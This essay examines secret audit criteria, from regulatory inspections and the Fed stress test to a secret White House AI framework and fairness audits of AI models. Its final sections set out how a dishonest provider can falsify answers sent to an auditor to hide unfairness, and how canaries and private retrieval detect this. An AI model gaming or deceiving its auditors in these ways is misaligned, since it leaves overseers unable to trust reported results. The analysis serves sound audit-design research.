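Secrecy also fails if the firm can fake items without knowing which ones the auditor will check. If faking costs 0.5 per item, faking all 100 costs 50, which is half the lower figure for honest compliance. Sometimes a single device can fake the whole test, as Volkswagen's software did. A firm will buy such a device if it costs less than both full compliance and the penalties for ignoring the standard.

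| Number of requirements really met, out of 100 | No faking | Firm can fake only items it knows the auditor will check | Firm can fake every item in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret list, compliance costs 1 | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Secret list, compliance costs 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Published list of 20, compliance costs 1 | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Published list of 20, compliance costs 3 | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The table assumes that the auditor never recognises a fake, but she may recognise a share d of the fakes she examines, and each one she recognises costs the firm the usual 10. If the list is published, she examines every faked item, so faking one costs the firm 0.5 + 10d on average. If honest compliance costs 1, it is cheaper once d exceeds 5 per cent. If the list is secret, she examines only a fifth of the requirements the firm might fake, so faking one in advance costs 0.5 + 2d on average, and honesty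 is cheaper only when d exceeds 25 per cent. An auditor who recognises one fake in ten would therefore get 20 requirements met by publishing her list and none by hiding it, while one who recognises one in three would get all 100 met by hiding it.

Secrecy is therefore most useful against a firm that has to prepare separately for each item and can't afford to prepare for all of them. It helps little when one trick works on the whole checklist, unless the auditor is good at spotting the trick. For an AI provider, the faking cost is the cost of test-specific training, and the value of secrecy depends on whether training on some questions also improves the model's answers to questions the provider hasn't seen.

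### Hidden weights and firms that dislike risk

Lazear's drivers and pupils respond only to averages, and the examiner hides the questions because she can't ask them all. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, ask whether hiding something can help even when the examiner measures everything. In their model, she hides how much each measure will count.

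Ederer and colleagues trace the idea of hiding the criteria to Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1830 that examiners of civil servants should conceal which part of a subject they would test, to make "aptitude of equal necessity in relation to every part". In a more recent example, the magazine U.S. News published the formula for its ranking of American law schools. Some schools then admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median entrance score, or created jobs for their own graduates to raise their employment figure. Ederer and colleagues think the usual case for opacity, including Bevan and Hood's, is incomplete because it ignores the harm that added risk does to the people being assessed.

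The model has an employer and a worker with two tasks. The worker finds one task easier, and only he knows which. A unit of effort on the harder task is as burdensome to him as λ units on the easier one, where λ is greater than 1. The employer wants him to balance his effort between the two. She can't see his effort, only a measure of performance on each task that is partly affected by luck, and she pays him a fixed sum plus a rate per unit of each measure.

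If she announces equal rates, the worker puts all his effort into the task he finds easier. She could get him to do both by paying λ times as much for the harder one, but she doesn't know which task that is. If she offers a choice of contracts, at least one kind of worker will pick the contract meant for the other kind and do only the task it overpays. Ederer and colleagues prove that no set of announced contracts of this form can get both kinds of worker to do some of both tasks, even when the worker's preference is very slight.

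Now suppose that the employer promises to toss a coin after the work is done. One task will earn a high rate β and the other a lower rate kβ, where k is less than 1, and the coin decides which is which. A worker who has done only one task is gambling on the coin. If he dislikes risk, he can protect himself by dividing his effort more evenly. As long as he does some of each task, the gap between his efforts on the two is

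ln[(λ − k)/(1 − kλ)] / [rβ(1 − k)],

where r measures how much he dislikes risk. The gap shrinks as r grows or as the two rates move further apart. Take λ = 1.2, β = 1 and k = 0, so that one task will earn nothing. A worker with r = 1 puts 0.31 units of effort into the task he prefers and 0.12 into the other. With r = 4 the figures are 0.23 and 0.19. A worker who doesn't mind risk at all does only the task he prefers, exactly as he would under announced equal rates.

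The coin toss makes the worker's pay less certain, so he will want higher average pay in return. Ederer and colleagues show that some announced contract is better for the employer if she knows which task the worker finds easier, if he dislikes risk too little to balance his efforts, or if she cares less about balance than he cares about his preferred task. Hiding the weights is better when she values balance highly and one of these conditions also holds: the worker only slightly prefers one task, he strongly dislikes risk and the measures contain little luck, or luck affects both measures in much the same way. They prove this for extreme cases and find the same pattern in numerical examples with more moderate values.

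These results depend on the employer using simple pay schemes in which each measure has a fixed rate. Ederer and colleagues acknowledge that a sufficiently complicated announced contract could give the worker the same incentives as the coin toss at a lower cost to the employer, but they reply that such a contract would be hard to describe and hard for a worker to understand. A regulator could make the same reply, since a penalty formula that firms don't understand is unlikely to guide them.

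In a regulatory audit, firms bear the risk themselves because the regulator doesn't usually pay them to accept an inspection, and some may raise their prices or leave the market. Firms also differ in how much the risk matters to them. A small care home whose licence depends on one inspection has a strong reason to spread its effort, while a large company facing a modest fine can treat it as an ordinary business cost. If hidden weights work only because firms fear the risk, they will probably work least well on the largest firms.

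### Giving less weight to what firms can manipulate

A regulator who can't keep a measure secret can still decide how much depends on it. *Improving Information from Manipulable Data* (Frankel and Kartik, 2019) studies how to judge people from data they can alter. One example is a search engine that ranks websites by their text, when some owners are better than others at adjusting their text to rank higher.

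Each website, or firm, has two hidden qualities. Its natural action, η, is the result it would produce if nothing depended on the measurement. Its gaming ability, γ, is how far it can raise that result when something does. If the judge gives the measurement a weight b, then in the simplest version of the model she sees

x = η + bγ.

The regulator wants to estimate a firm's quality, η, from its audit result, x, but the more weight she gives to x, the more of x is due to gaming. She loses information because some firms game better than others, so a high result may come from a good firm or from a skilful gamer. If every firm gamed equally well, she could subtract the same amount from each result.

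Frankel and Kartik work out a case in which η and γ vary equally and independently. A naive judge, who set her rule before anyone had a reason to game, uses a weight of 1. If she then notices the gaming and keeps re-estimating the relation and adjusting her rule until it stops changing, the weight settles at about 0.68. The most accurate rule has a weight of about 0.59. If the naive judge has already allowed for the average amount of gaming, her average squared error under their formula is 1, no better than if she ignored the data. The error is about 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and about 0.29 at 0.59.

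The gain from the last step is modest. Once firms have responded to a weight of 0.59 by gaming less, the data are more reliable, and a weight of 0.74 would give the judge a better estimate. But if firms expect her to switch to 0.74, they will game more. To keep the gain, she therefore has to commit in advance to giving the data less weight than their reliability would seem to justify. Frankel and Kartik add that she should reduce the weight most for the measures that are easiest to manipulate. In credit scoring, that would mean relying more on the length of a borrower's history and less on how much of the available credit the borrower is currently using.

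Frankel and Kartik (2019) find in *Muddled Information* that raising the stakes makes people's actions reveal more about their gaming ability and less about their natural behaviour. Letting more observers see the same actions can therefore make those actions less informative to the original observer. If an inspector's private score becomes a public rating, for example, firms' actions may tell the inspector less, because firms now have customers to impress too.

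This seems to conflict with Lazear, for whom a higher penalty makes secrecy more effective, but the two models value firms' responses differently. In Lazear's model, a firm responds to a penalty by doing what the standard requires, so stronger incentives are good. Frankel and Kartik treat the whole response as gaming that benefits no one else, and say their result can reverse if the judge wants higher actions for their own sake. A regulator checking fridge temperatures should probably follow Lazear if most owners would respond by buying better fridges, and Frankel and Kartik if most would just fill in the log.

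### What a regulator needs to know to choose

A regulator already knows how many requirements it can check, and it can look up the penalties firms have paid, which may be much lower than the legal maximum. It also needs to know what compliance costs, but firms know this better and have a reason to exaggerate. In the example, a firm whose cost is 1 would spend 100 under a secret list, 66 under the announced pool and 20 under a published list. If the firm can persuade the regulator that its cost is 3, it will get one of the easier arrangements.

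When the regulator can't tell which firms have high costs, the announced pool is the safer choice. All firms meet the 66 requirements in the pool, whereas under complete secrecy low-cost firms meet 100 and high-cost firms meet none. Secrecy therefore yields more compliance on average only if at least two-thirds of firms have low costs. This comparison assumes that the requirements matter equally. If a few of them prevent most of the harm, the regulator needs to know which ones to check more often. Some secret lists may also be unlawful or unfair, even if they increase average compliance.

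The costs of faking are harder to find out. The regulator needs to know what it costs a firm to fake one item it expects the auditor to check, what it costs to fake all of them, and how often an auditor would notice. It must also judge how soon firms will learn a secret list and, if it hides the weights, whether firms dislike risk enough to spread their effort. The regulator can learn almost none of this from pass rates, because a successful fake counts as a pass. To estimate how common faking is, an auditor has to check the same requirement in a second way the firm didn't prepare for, as the West Virginia engineers did with Volkswagen's cars.

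## What secret criteria cost in fairness, law and scrutiny

A regulator can use Lazear's arithmetic to estimate how much compliance a secret list will produce. But the arithmetic leaves out how secrecy affects firms that are trying to comply and outsiders who want to know whether the regulator is checking the right things.

American school examinations have raised both problems. Boser (2001), in *An Examination in Secrecy*, describes Andrew Renner, a 16-year-old in Arizona who twice failed the writing test he needed for his diploma. He had written only as much as he thought he needed to, and he complained that the state kept the questions secret until exam day. When Arizona first held the exam, 90 per cent of students failed. The state's largest newspaper sued to see the questions, partly to find out why so many had failed. Without the questions, nobody outside the education department could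 tell whether the schools had taught badly or the test was bad.

### The case for publication

The legal philosopher Lon Fuller gave the classic argument against secret rules in *The Morality of Law* (1964). He imagines a king, Rex, who announces that he will decide cases by a written code but keep its contents a state secret. His subjects resent this. Fuller lists such secrecy as one of eight ways to fail to make law at all, because people can't follow a rule if they have no way to find out what it is.

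Fuller accepts that most people never read the laws but thinks publishing them still matters. People copy others who know the rules, critics can object to bad rules, and anyone can check whether officials apply the rules as written. The same goes for audits. Few café owners would read a full inspection manual, but their trade association would, and so might a journalist who suspected that inspectors were easier on some cafés than others.

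Secrecy also favours firms that can learn the checklist by hiring a former inspector or by watching inspections at many sites. In Hart District, the owner of a single low-risk café may see an officer at work only once in three years. A company with 36 such cafés sees one every month on average, and can use what it learns at all of them. A small honest firm therefore has to guess what is on the list while competing with larger firms that know.

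This is a strong argument against hiding rules, but a much weaker one against hiding where an inspector will look. An owner who knows that all his fridges must be cold doesn't need to know which one the inspector will open.

### Rules for the public and rules for officials

Meir Dan-Cohen's *Decision Rules and Conduct Rules* (1984) offers a way to tell these cases apart. Following Bentham, he distinguishes conduct rules, which tell the public how to behave, from decision rules, which tell officials how to treat people who may have broken them. He imagines the public and the officials in separate soundproof rooms, so that a legislator can give each group a different message.

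Duress is one of Dan-Cohen's examples. The legislator could tell the public that a threat never excuses a crime, and tell judges to excuse people who gave in to threats that hardly anyone could have resisted. If the public heard what judges were told, some people would give in too easily. In practice, the two messages can't be kept fully separate, because newspapers report trials and lawyers advise clients. Dan-Cohen argues that the law still relies on some separation between them, and that this need not violate the rule of law.

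In an audit, the published standard is a conduct rule and the private checklist looks like a decision rule. But a private checklist can be harsher than the published standard, and Dan-Cohen's duress example doesn't support that, because its hidden rule is lenient and a defendant who learns of it in court is better off than expected. A regulator can test each hidden item by asking whether a firm that fully meets the standard, on a reasonable reading, could still fail the item. If so, the item is really a conduct rule and Fuller's objection applies; otherwise, it is only a way of collecting evidence.

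A private checklist is easiest to defend when the standard is precise. If the standard requires a kitchen to keep chilled food at 8°C or below, an inspector can fairly conceal which fridges she will check and that she will bring her own thermometer, but she can't fairly fail every fridge above 5°C. If the standard says only that food must be "kept cold", any temperature limit she uses is a secret rule. When New York City named the bias measures for hiring software, vendors learnt what to aim for, but an auditor could still have concealed which job applications she would use to calculate them.

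Even an item that passes this test can produce a wrong result. The thermometer may be faulty, or the officer may open the fridge just after a delivery. A firm can contest such a mistake only if it learns afterwards which item it failed and what the officer found. The regulator then has to treat that item as public, so a fair appeal shortens the secret list.

### How American law draws the line

The US Freedom of Information Act gives anyone the right to request a federal agency's records, subject to nine exemptions. It also requires agencies to make public, without waiting for a request, staff manuals and instructions that affect the public. An agency that wants to keep a checklist private therefore needs an exemption.

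The closest fit is Exemption 7(E), which applies only to records compiled for law enforcement. An agency may withhold investigative techniques and procedures, and it may withhold guidelines if disclosure "could reasonably be expected to risk circumvention of the law". Courts disagree about whether techniques must meet that condition too. In *Mayer Brown v. IRS* (2009), a law firm asked the IRS for its guidelines on settling disputes over a type of tax shelter. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., allowed the IRS to withhold them because a taxpayer tempted by such a shelter could use them to estimate what getting caught would cost. The court set a low bar, requiring only a chance of a reasonably expected risk. The exemption's wording doesn't require judges to weigh that risk against the benefits of publication.

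Before 2011, agencies often relied on Exemption 2 instead, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". Many courts had stretched this to cover almost any internal document that would help people get round the law. Glen Milner had asked the Navy for data and maps showing how far an explosion at its ammunition depot in Washington State might reach. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court ruled eight to one that the exemption didn't cover them, because "personnel" means matters such as hiring, pay and discipline. It said the Navy could still try other exemptions or ask Congress for a new one. Since *Milner*, an agency can't withhold a checklist just because it is an internal document that firms might misuse. The agency has to connect the checklist to law enforcement or find another ground, such as national security.

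Congress gave the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) a separate legal ground for keeping its audit criteria secret. The IRS scores tax returns with a secret formula that predicts how likely an audit is to change the tax due. It builds the formula from the results of earlier audits, including many of randomly chosen taxpayers. Philip and Susan Long sued for the underlying data and won an important appeal in 1979. Congress responded in 1981 with a law that lets the IRS withhold its selection standards, and the data behind them, if the Treasury Secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair enforcement.

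This secrecy does fairly well on the test derived from Dan-Cohen. Tax law is public, and the score only helps the IRS choose whom to audit. A taxpayer with a high score and a correct return owes no more tax, though he may lose time and have to pay an accountant. Outsiders still can't easily see whether the IRS chooses fairly. Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, estimated that the IRS audited Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of others. Much of the difference came from audits of people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers had to infer it from names and addresses, and they needed access to confidential tax records.

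### The Federal Reserve's stress test

The most thorough recent debate about secret criteria concerns American banks. Each year the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, estimates how much large banks would lose in a hypothetical recession. In the 2026 scenario, unemployment reaches 10 per cent, house prices fall by about 30 per cent and commercial property prices fall by 39 per cent (Federal Reserve, 2026). The Fed uses models, or sets of equations, to estimate each bank's losses from these figures. Since 2020 the results have helped determine how much capital, meaning shareholders' money that can absorb losses, each bank must hold.

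The Fed published its stress-test scenarios and general descriptions of its models but withheld the full equations. It feared that banks would change their investments to improve their results without becoming safer, and that they would copy its models. Ben Bernanke, then its chairman, warned in 2013 of a "model monoculture", in which every bank's model could fail in the same way at the same time.

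Suppose a certain type of loan would lose 5 per cent of its value in a severe recession, but the Fed's model predicts 3 per cent. A bank that knows this can make $100 billion of these loans and set aside capital for a loss of $3 billion when the true figure is $5 billion. If the model is secret, the bank can't deliberately pick loans whose losses the model underestimates. But the bank may also fear that the model predicts 8 per cent, and so refuse to make sound loans.

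Leitner and Williams (2023), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, analyse this trade-off mathematically. Revealing the model leads to gaming, while hiding it can make banks invest too little in assets that benefit society. Secrecy may thus make banks too cautious, unlike Lazear's drivers, who may take too many risks when patrols are secret. The regulator can correct the underinvestment by making the secret test easier to pass, but Leitner and Williams find that some disclosure may still be best, for instance if capital shortages would do little harm.

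In December 2024 the Fed announced that it would revise the stress test, and banking groups sued it that same month. According to Hintze (2026), they complained that the opaque models produced volatile results. They also argued that the models and scenarios set binding requirements, so the Fed was legally required to publish them for comment first, as it would any other rule. They had a good case under the criterion derived from Dan-Cohen, because the Fed's models help set how much capital a bank must hold, whereas the tax formula only selects returns for examination. A bank can't work out its capital requirement in advance without knowing the models.

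Several of the Fed's governors sympathised. Michelle Bowman, its vice chair for supervision, regretted that it had acted "only after a lawsuit became inevitable", according to FindKnowDo's *Fed Proposes Greater Transparency in Stress Testing Framework*. Governor Stephen Miran, quoted by American Banker, argued that the test had never faced the scrutiny that publication would bring. In October 2025 the Federal Reserve (2025) asked for comments on its models, its scenario design and the scenarios for 2026. The model documents cover equations, variables, assumptions and the reasons for them, according to FindKnowDo. That December, according to the Federal Reserve's *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability Proposals Q&As* (2025), the Fed also published results for the 2025 test under both the existing and the proposed models, which let outsiders compare them.

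On 30 September 2026 the Fed's board approved the changes by six votes to one (Campbell, 2026, *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*). The Fed will ask for public comments every year on the scenarios and on any important changes to the models. From 2028 it will average each bank's two latest results to set its capital requirement. The Fed estimates that these changes will roughly halve the yearly swings in requirements without materially changing their total (TNOnline, *BC dos EUA encerra alterações para elevar transparência e responsabilidade*). The rules also add a second hypothetical market shock for banks with large trading businesses, and the Fed will count whichever shock causes a bank the greater loss. A bank that arranges its trades to survive one published shock may therefore do badly in the other.

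Michael Barr cast the only vote against the Fed's stress test reform. He said the test would lose credibility and no longer assess large banks' capital effectively, which would put the economy at risk. *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*, 鲍's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn, includes a different criticism from Christopher Appel, a former Fed official now at the campaign group Better Markets. He thinks the Fed should stop using the test to set capital requirements and instead use it as a flexible way to find weaknesses. That would ease the dispute, because banks would have less reason to game the test and a weaker claim to see the models.

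Nobody yet knows whether Barr is right. The Federal Reserve (2026) reports that all 32 banks stayed above their minimum capital in the 2026 test, but it ran that test largely with the previous year's models and had already decided that the results wouldn't change capital requirements. The 2027 test will be the first with models that take public comments into account. If banks then move towards assets for which the Fed predicts lower losses than other evidence suggests, Barr's fear will look justified. Publishing a model is riskier than publishing a scenario, because the Fed can record what a bank owns before it announces the scenario, while the model's equations stay useful to the bank for as long as the Fed keeps using them.

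### A secret White House framework for AI models

In a September 2026 essay about outside evaluators, Anton Leicht refers to the White House's "secret framework" for AI companies. The framework comes from an executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order told officials to design a voluntary scheme by 1 August (Morrison Foerster, *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*). Under the scheme, developers may give the government access to their most advanced models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other "trusted partners". The order also provides for classified benchmarks run by the National Security Agency, the US electronic intelligence service (Ropes & Gray, 2026).

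The White House finished its framework for testing AI models by early August but did not publish it. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* points out that the public can't tell what standards companies have to meet, and that neither side has to disclose the results or even say that a review took place. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, did say the company had submitted its Astra model, and called the process "productive".

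Protect Democracy, a non-profit group, requested the documents and sued on 1 September. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes a first release of 132 pages with nearly everything of interest blacked out. At the end of October, the government refused to release any of a further 60 pages, including a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". According to Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), the government withheld that document citing national security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and the confidentiality of internal deliberations and advice. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reports the refusal, which came despite the government's agreement with the group in September.

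The government did not cite Exemption 7(E), and its stated grounds do not include a fear that companies would game the review. The exemption would fit poorly anyway, because it is hard to see what law a company would circumvent by doing well in a voluntary test.

Some of the companies under review also seem to know more than the public does. Semafor's *The White House maintains a little obscurity for AI security* reports that the White House said it had discussed the framework with OpenAI and Anthropic. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the preview largely left out open-source developers, and that a coalition of left-wing and right-wing groups wants the document published. This would be a poor way to prevent gaming, if that were the aim, because the large firms have apparently seen at least part of the framework, while small competitors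 and outside critics have not. The same criticism may not apply to the classified benchmark questions, since nobody has said publicly whether any company has seen them.

Semafor's columnist partly defends the secrecy. He thinks that the government doesn't yet have a real safety test to hide, and that the reviews mainly give it early notice of what new models can do. He considers it sensible to keep some of that knowledge private because it would be useful in attacking or defending computer systems. This is a reasonable argument for classifying particular findings and test tasks, but not for keeping the public from knowing which models the framework covers.

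### Publishing part of the test

Homeland Security Newswire's *The White House's Secret AI Testing Framework Threatens Trust and Innovation* argues that the government should publish its definitions and criteria, but accepts that it must hide details that could help someone carry out a cyberattack. This combination of a public standard and private items is the most obvious compromise. It meets Fuller's main objection if the standard is precise enough for a firm to follow. However, outsiders still can't tell whether the hidden items measure what the standard requires, and the firms with the best contacts may still learn those items first.

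A regulator can also release items after using them. Boser found that six American states published all their school tests after every sitting, while 17 released some of theirs. Massachusetts published nearly all its questions, and tried out new ones alongside those that counted towards pupils' marks so that it had replacements ready. Jeffrey Nellhaus, who ran the programme, put the cost at $500,000 to $750,000 a year, or 10 to 15 per cent of the budget. Arizona's schools superintendent estimated that releasing all her state's exams would raise annual testing costs eight-fold, from about $1 million. Both officials were defending existing policies, but the Massachusetts figure at least came from a state that was publishing its tests. A regulator that buys a ready-made test may not be able to release it, because the company that wrote the questions usually owns them.

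Releasing old questions lets outsiders find mistakes in them and shows firms or pupils what the examiner expects, but it also makes coaching easier. Teachers in Texas told pupils to choose the answer with a division in it whenever a question contained the words "if" and "times", so a pupil could get "If six times a number equals 54" right without understanding the algebra. Releasing old items is therefore safest when the new ones differ from them in substance. Even then, a regulator can't release some retired items, such as a task that shows how to break into a power station's computers.

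An independent body can examine the hidden items and report on whether they are fair and accurate. Lawrence Rudner, an assessment researcher at the University of Maryland, recommended this for school tests, with universities as possible reviewers, and accepted that states might release only a couple of questions. Elzayn and colleagues' work on tax audits shows that researchers with access to confidential records can find a serious problem. But a reviewer can't tell firms what is on the list, and outside review may not satisfy them. From 2012 a council of academics advised the Fed on how it checked its stress-test models, but the banks still sued.

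The reviewers also need to be free to publish their criticisms. In the United States the natural reviewer for AI would be the small Commerce Department centre that tests new models, but Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the government had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to a White House office. Such a body could perhaps find errors in the White House's own framework, but it would find it hard to make them public.

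## Hiding the audited questions from an AI provider

A regulator can avoid publishing its questions, but it usually has to send them to the provider's computers to test an AI model. The provider can then read the questions, work out what the regulator is measuring and change the model's answers before returning them.

Computer scientists have studied this problem mostly in fairness audits, where a regulator checks whether a model that makes yes-or-no decisions treats two groups of people alike. In these audits, researchers can calculate how many answers a provider has to falsify and how likely the auditor is to notice.

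### Measuring a gap in approval rates

Suppose a bank uses a model to decide on loans, and an auditor wants to know whether it treats men and women alike. She can't see inside the model, so she sends it a set of loan applications (the audit set) and records which ones it approves. She then calculates the gap:

gap = share of men approved − share of women approved.

If the model approves 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women, the gap is 0.15. The auditor chooses a tolerance in advance, say 0.05, and the provider passes if the gap in either direction is no larger. Researchers call a gap of zero demographic parity. Demographic parity is a crude measure of fairness because it ignores whether the applicants could repay. Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025), in *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, consider it the easiest fairness measure to manipulate, because a provider can satisfy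 it by changing outcomes without making the model more accurate for either group.

A dishonest provider can keep using its real model for customers and alter some of the answers it sends to the auditor. Turning one rejection into an approval in a group of 200 people raises that group's approval rate by 1/200. In a group of 40 it raises the rate by 1/40, so the provider does best to alter answers about the smaller group. Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues (2026), in *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers*, show that it must alter at least

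(gap − tolerance) × size of the smaller group

answers, rounded up. In their example, an auditor sends 400 questions, half about each group, and the model's gap exceeds the tolerance by 0.01. The provider can hide this by altering two answers.

### Why the auditor's expectations have to stay private

The auditor may notice altered answers if they look odd. She knows roughly how a competent lending model behaves, and would be suspicious if the audited model refused someone with a high income and no debts. She can therefore check both whether the answers are fair and whether an honest provider's model might give them.

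Garcia Bourrée and colleagues prove that a provider can always pass both the fairness test and the plausibility test if it knows what the auditor considers plausible. At least one possible set of answers to the audit questions must be both fair and plausible, because otherwise the auditor could condemn the provider without asking it anything. A provider that knows both tests can find such a set and send it, whatever its real model does.

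The proof rules out the common practice of judging plausibility by a public dataset, or by models that anyone can download, because these give the provider what it needs to game the audit. The proof doesn't show how hard it is to find suitable answers, but existing software makes it fairly easy. Developers have methods for adjusting a model's decisions until they are fair, and Garcia Bourrée and colleagues adapted four of these to adjust only the answers that the auditor sees.

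The proposed remedy is a private labelled dataset, a set of cases for which the auditor knows the correct outcome and the provider doesn't know that she does. For loans, the label might be whether each borrower repaid. The auditor compares the provider's answers with her labels and accuses it of manipulation if the share that disagree exceeds a threshold. The provider can't see the labels, so its best plan is to make its answers fair while changing as few as possible.

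The threshold has to allow for honest mistakes, and a dishonest provider can exploit that allowance. Suppose the auditor has 1,000 labelled cases, 500 from each group, and sets the threshold at 15 per cent because that is about the error rate of the best available models. If the provider's real model gets only 12 per cent wrong, the provider can change 30 correct answers to wrong ones without crossing the threshold. That hides a gap of 30/500, or 0.06, between the groups. A bigger dataset doesn't help, because with 10,000 cases the provider could change 300 answers and hide the same gap.

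The experiments mostly agree with this arithmetic. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues trained models to predict employment from US census records and to recognise features in photographs of celebrities, and varied the number of audit questions from 100 to 5,000. When the task was to judge whether a celebrity was smiling, the gap a provider could hide shrank towards zero as the audit grew. That task is easy, so honest models differ little in accuracy and the auditor can set a tight threshold. In the other cases they show, some unfairness stayed hidden even in the largest audits.

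Another difficulty arises if the labels show equal approval rates for both groups. A provider that evens out its answers moves them closer to what the auditor expects, and under the paper's assumptions she has no chance of detecting the manipulation. The method works better when the correct outcomes differ between the groups, because a provider that fakes equal approval rates then has to contradict some of the labels.

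### Questions whose answers the auditor already knows

An auditor can set a much stricter test if she knows how the unaltered model answers a question, and not only the right answer. A canary is an audit question for which she already knows the unaltered model's answer. If the provider sends a different answer to even one canary, she has caught it altering the model's answers.

Suppose the provider alters m of the n answers in the audit set, which contains k canaries. Any one canary has a chance of m/n of being among the altered answers. The provider may recognise some canaries and leave them alone, so Godinot and colleagues multiply this by q, the chance that it doesn't recognise one. The chance that at least one canary exposes the provider is then

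1 − (1 − qm/n)<sup>k</sup>.

If q is 0.8, each canary has a chance of 0.8 × 2/400, or 0.004, of exposing the provider that altered two answers in 400. With 50 canaries, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.996<sup>50</sup>, or about 18 per cent. The auditor would miss the deception about four times out of five, even though an eighth of her questions were canaries.

Canaries are also hard to obtain. Godinot and colleagues suggest either paying people to label them or submitting them to the provider's public service before the audit. Human labels are safe only for questions so clear that any reasonable model would give the same answer. One model in the experiments uses the COMPAS dataset to predict whether American defendants will reoffend, and it is right about 67 per cent of the time. If an auditor labelled 50 random canaries with what the defendants actually did, an honest provider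 would match all 50 labels in about two of every billion audits. For most questions, the auditor therefore needs the answers that the model gives to ordinary users.

### Fetching answers without revealing which ones

Godinot and colleagues combine canaries with a way of hiding the audit set. Their protocol has four steps:

1. The auditor and the provider agree on a candidate set, a large collection of questions that both can see. Either side may propose it, and the other can ask for additions or deletions until it resembles the people the model really serves.
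2. The provider runs its model on every question in the candidate set and stores the answers. It sends the auditor a digest, a short code computed from all of them. She can't read the answers from the digest, but she can use it to detect any later change to them.
3. The auditor secretly picks the audit set at random from the candidate set, adds her canaries, and fetches only those answers by private information retrieval.
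4. She calculates the gap, checks the canaries and gives her verdict.

Private information retrieval is a cryptographic method for fetching an entry from a database without the database's owner learning which entry was fetched. Suppose the provider has stored the answers 1, 0 and 1, and the auditor wants the third. She encrypts the numbers 0, 0 and 1 and sends them. The encryption lets the provider do arithmetic on the numbers without decrypting them, so it multiplies each one by the stored answer in the same position and adds the results. The total is an encrypted 1, which only the auditor can read. The provider can't tell an encrypted 0 from an encrypted 1, so it doesn't learn which answer she wanted.

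In Godinot and colleagues' measurements, privately fetching an entry took only about a millisecond from a database of 128 kibibytes, which can hold roughly a million yes-or-no answers, and under four seconds from one of 8 gibibytes. The protocol also protects the provider's trade secrets, since the auditor sees no more answers than she would in an ordinary audit. The auditor could instead encrypt the questions and have the provider run its model on them. This would remove the need for a candidate set, but it is far slower, because the provider must do encrypted arithmetic for every layer of the model, and it often requires changes to the model.

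### How much does hiding the audit set help?

Godinot and colleagues applied the protocol to three datasets, covering credit card defaults, American defendants and hateful Twitter posts. They trained real models and measured the models' gaps, but calculated the deception from formulas. For each dataset, they set the tolerance at half the model's gap, used half the candidate set as the audit set, and assumed the provider aimed to pass four times out of five.

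For COMPAS, with defendants grouped by race, a provider that knows the audit set needs to alter 39 answers, compared with 156 under the protocol. With 50 canaries, the protocol raises the auditor's chance of catching the provider from 67.89 to 89.96 per cent. For the Twitter dataset, HateDay, it raises the chance only from 1.52 to 2.81 per cent. When there are few canaries, the protocol roughly doubles the chance of detection in every case.

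The paper's abstract says that under the protocol a provider "must falsify a significantly larger number of responses". The theorem behind the figure of 156 proves something weaker. It says that the provider will pass with probability at least 1 − δ if it alters

(gap − tolerance + γ) × size of the smaller group in the candidate set

answers, where γ = √(2 ln(4/δ) / size of the smaller group in the audit set). The margin γ allows for bad luck, since a random audit set may show a larger gap than the whole candidate set. This many alterations are enough to pass, but the theorem doesn't show that a provider who makes fewer will fail.

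The margin is very large. For COMPAS by race, the gap is 0.164, the tolerance is 0.082 and γ is about 0.113. To satisfy the formula, the provider would have to reduce the gap to 0.082 − 0.113, which is impossible because it is below zero. In such cases, Godinot and colleagues have the provider remove the gap entirely. This happens in all seven combinations of dataset and group that they report, so they are comparing a provider that knows the audit set and removes half the gap with one that doesn't know it and removes the whole gap.

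This matters because the chance of detection depends on the share of answers altered. The table applies the same formulas, with 50 canaries and q = 0.8, to other choices the provider could make.

| COMPAS by race | Answers altered | Share altered | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the audit set, removes half the gap | 39 of 1,389 | 2.8% | 68% |
| Knows the audit set, removes the whole gap | 78 of 1,389 | 5.6% | 90% |
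| Doesn't know the audit set, removes half the gap | 78 of 2,778 | 2.8% | 68% |
| Doesn't know the audit set, removes the whole gap | 156 of 2,778 | 5.6% | 90% |

Hiding the audit set does not change what the canaries detect if the provider removes the same part of the gap either way. Detection doubles only because the informed provider removes half the gap, while the uninformed one removes all of it. If Godinot and colleagues had set the tolerance at a quarter of the gap, the informed provider would have had to remove three-quarters, and hiding the set would have increased detection by a factor of about four-thirds instead of two.

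Hiding the audit set still has some value. A provider that removes exactly half the gap across the candidate set would pass the fairness test only about half the time, because the random audit set is as likely to show a gap above the tolerance as below it. A cautious provider would therefore remove a little more. By the usual approximation for random samples, about 94 alterations would let it pass four times out of five, and 50 canaries would detect the alterations about 75 per cent of the time. Counting both ways of failing, a provider that knows the audit set succeeds in its deception about one time in three, compared with at best about one in five for a provider that doesn't. This comparison assumes approval rates near one half, where random samples vary most, so the true benefit may be smaller.

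Enlarging the candidate set adds little protection. With ten times as many questions, the provider has to alter ten times as many answers, but these are the same share of the total, so the canaries are no more likely to catch it. The extra alterations don't deter the provider either, because each one only changes an entry in a table that no customer sees and costs it no money.

### Small groups, poor candidate sets and later changes

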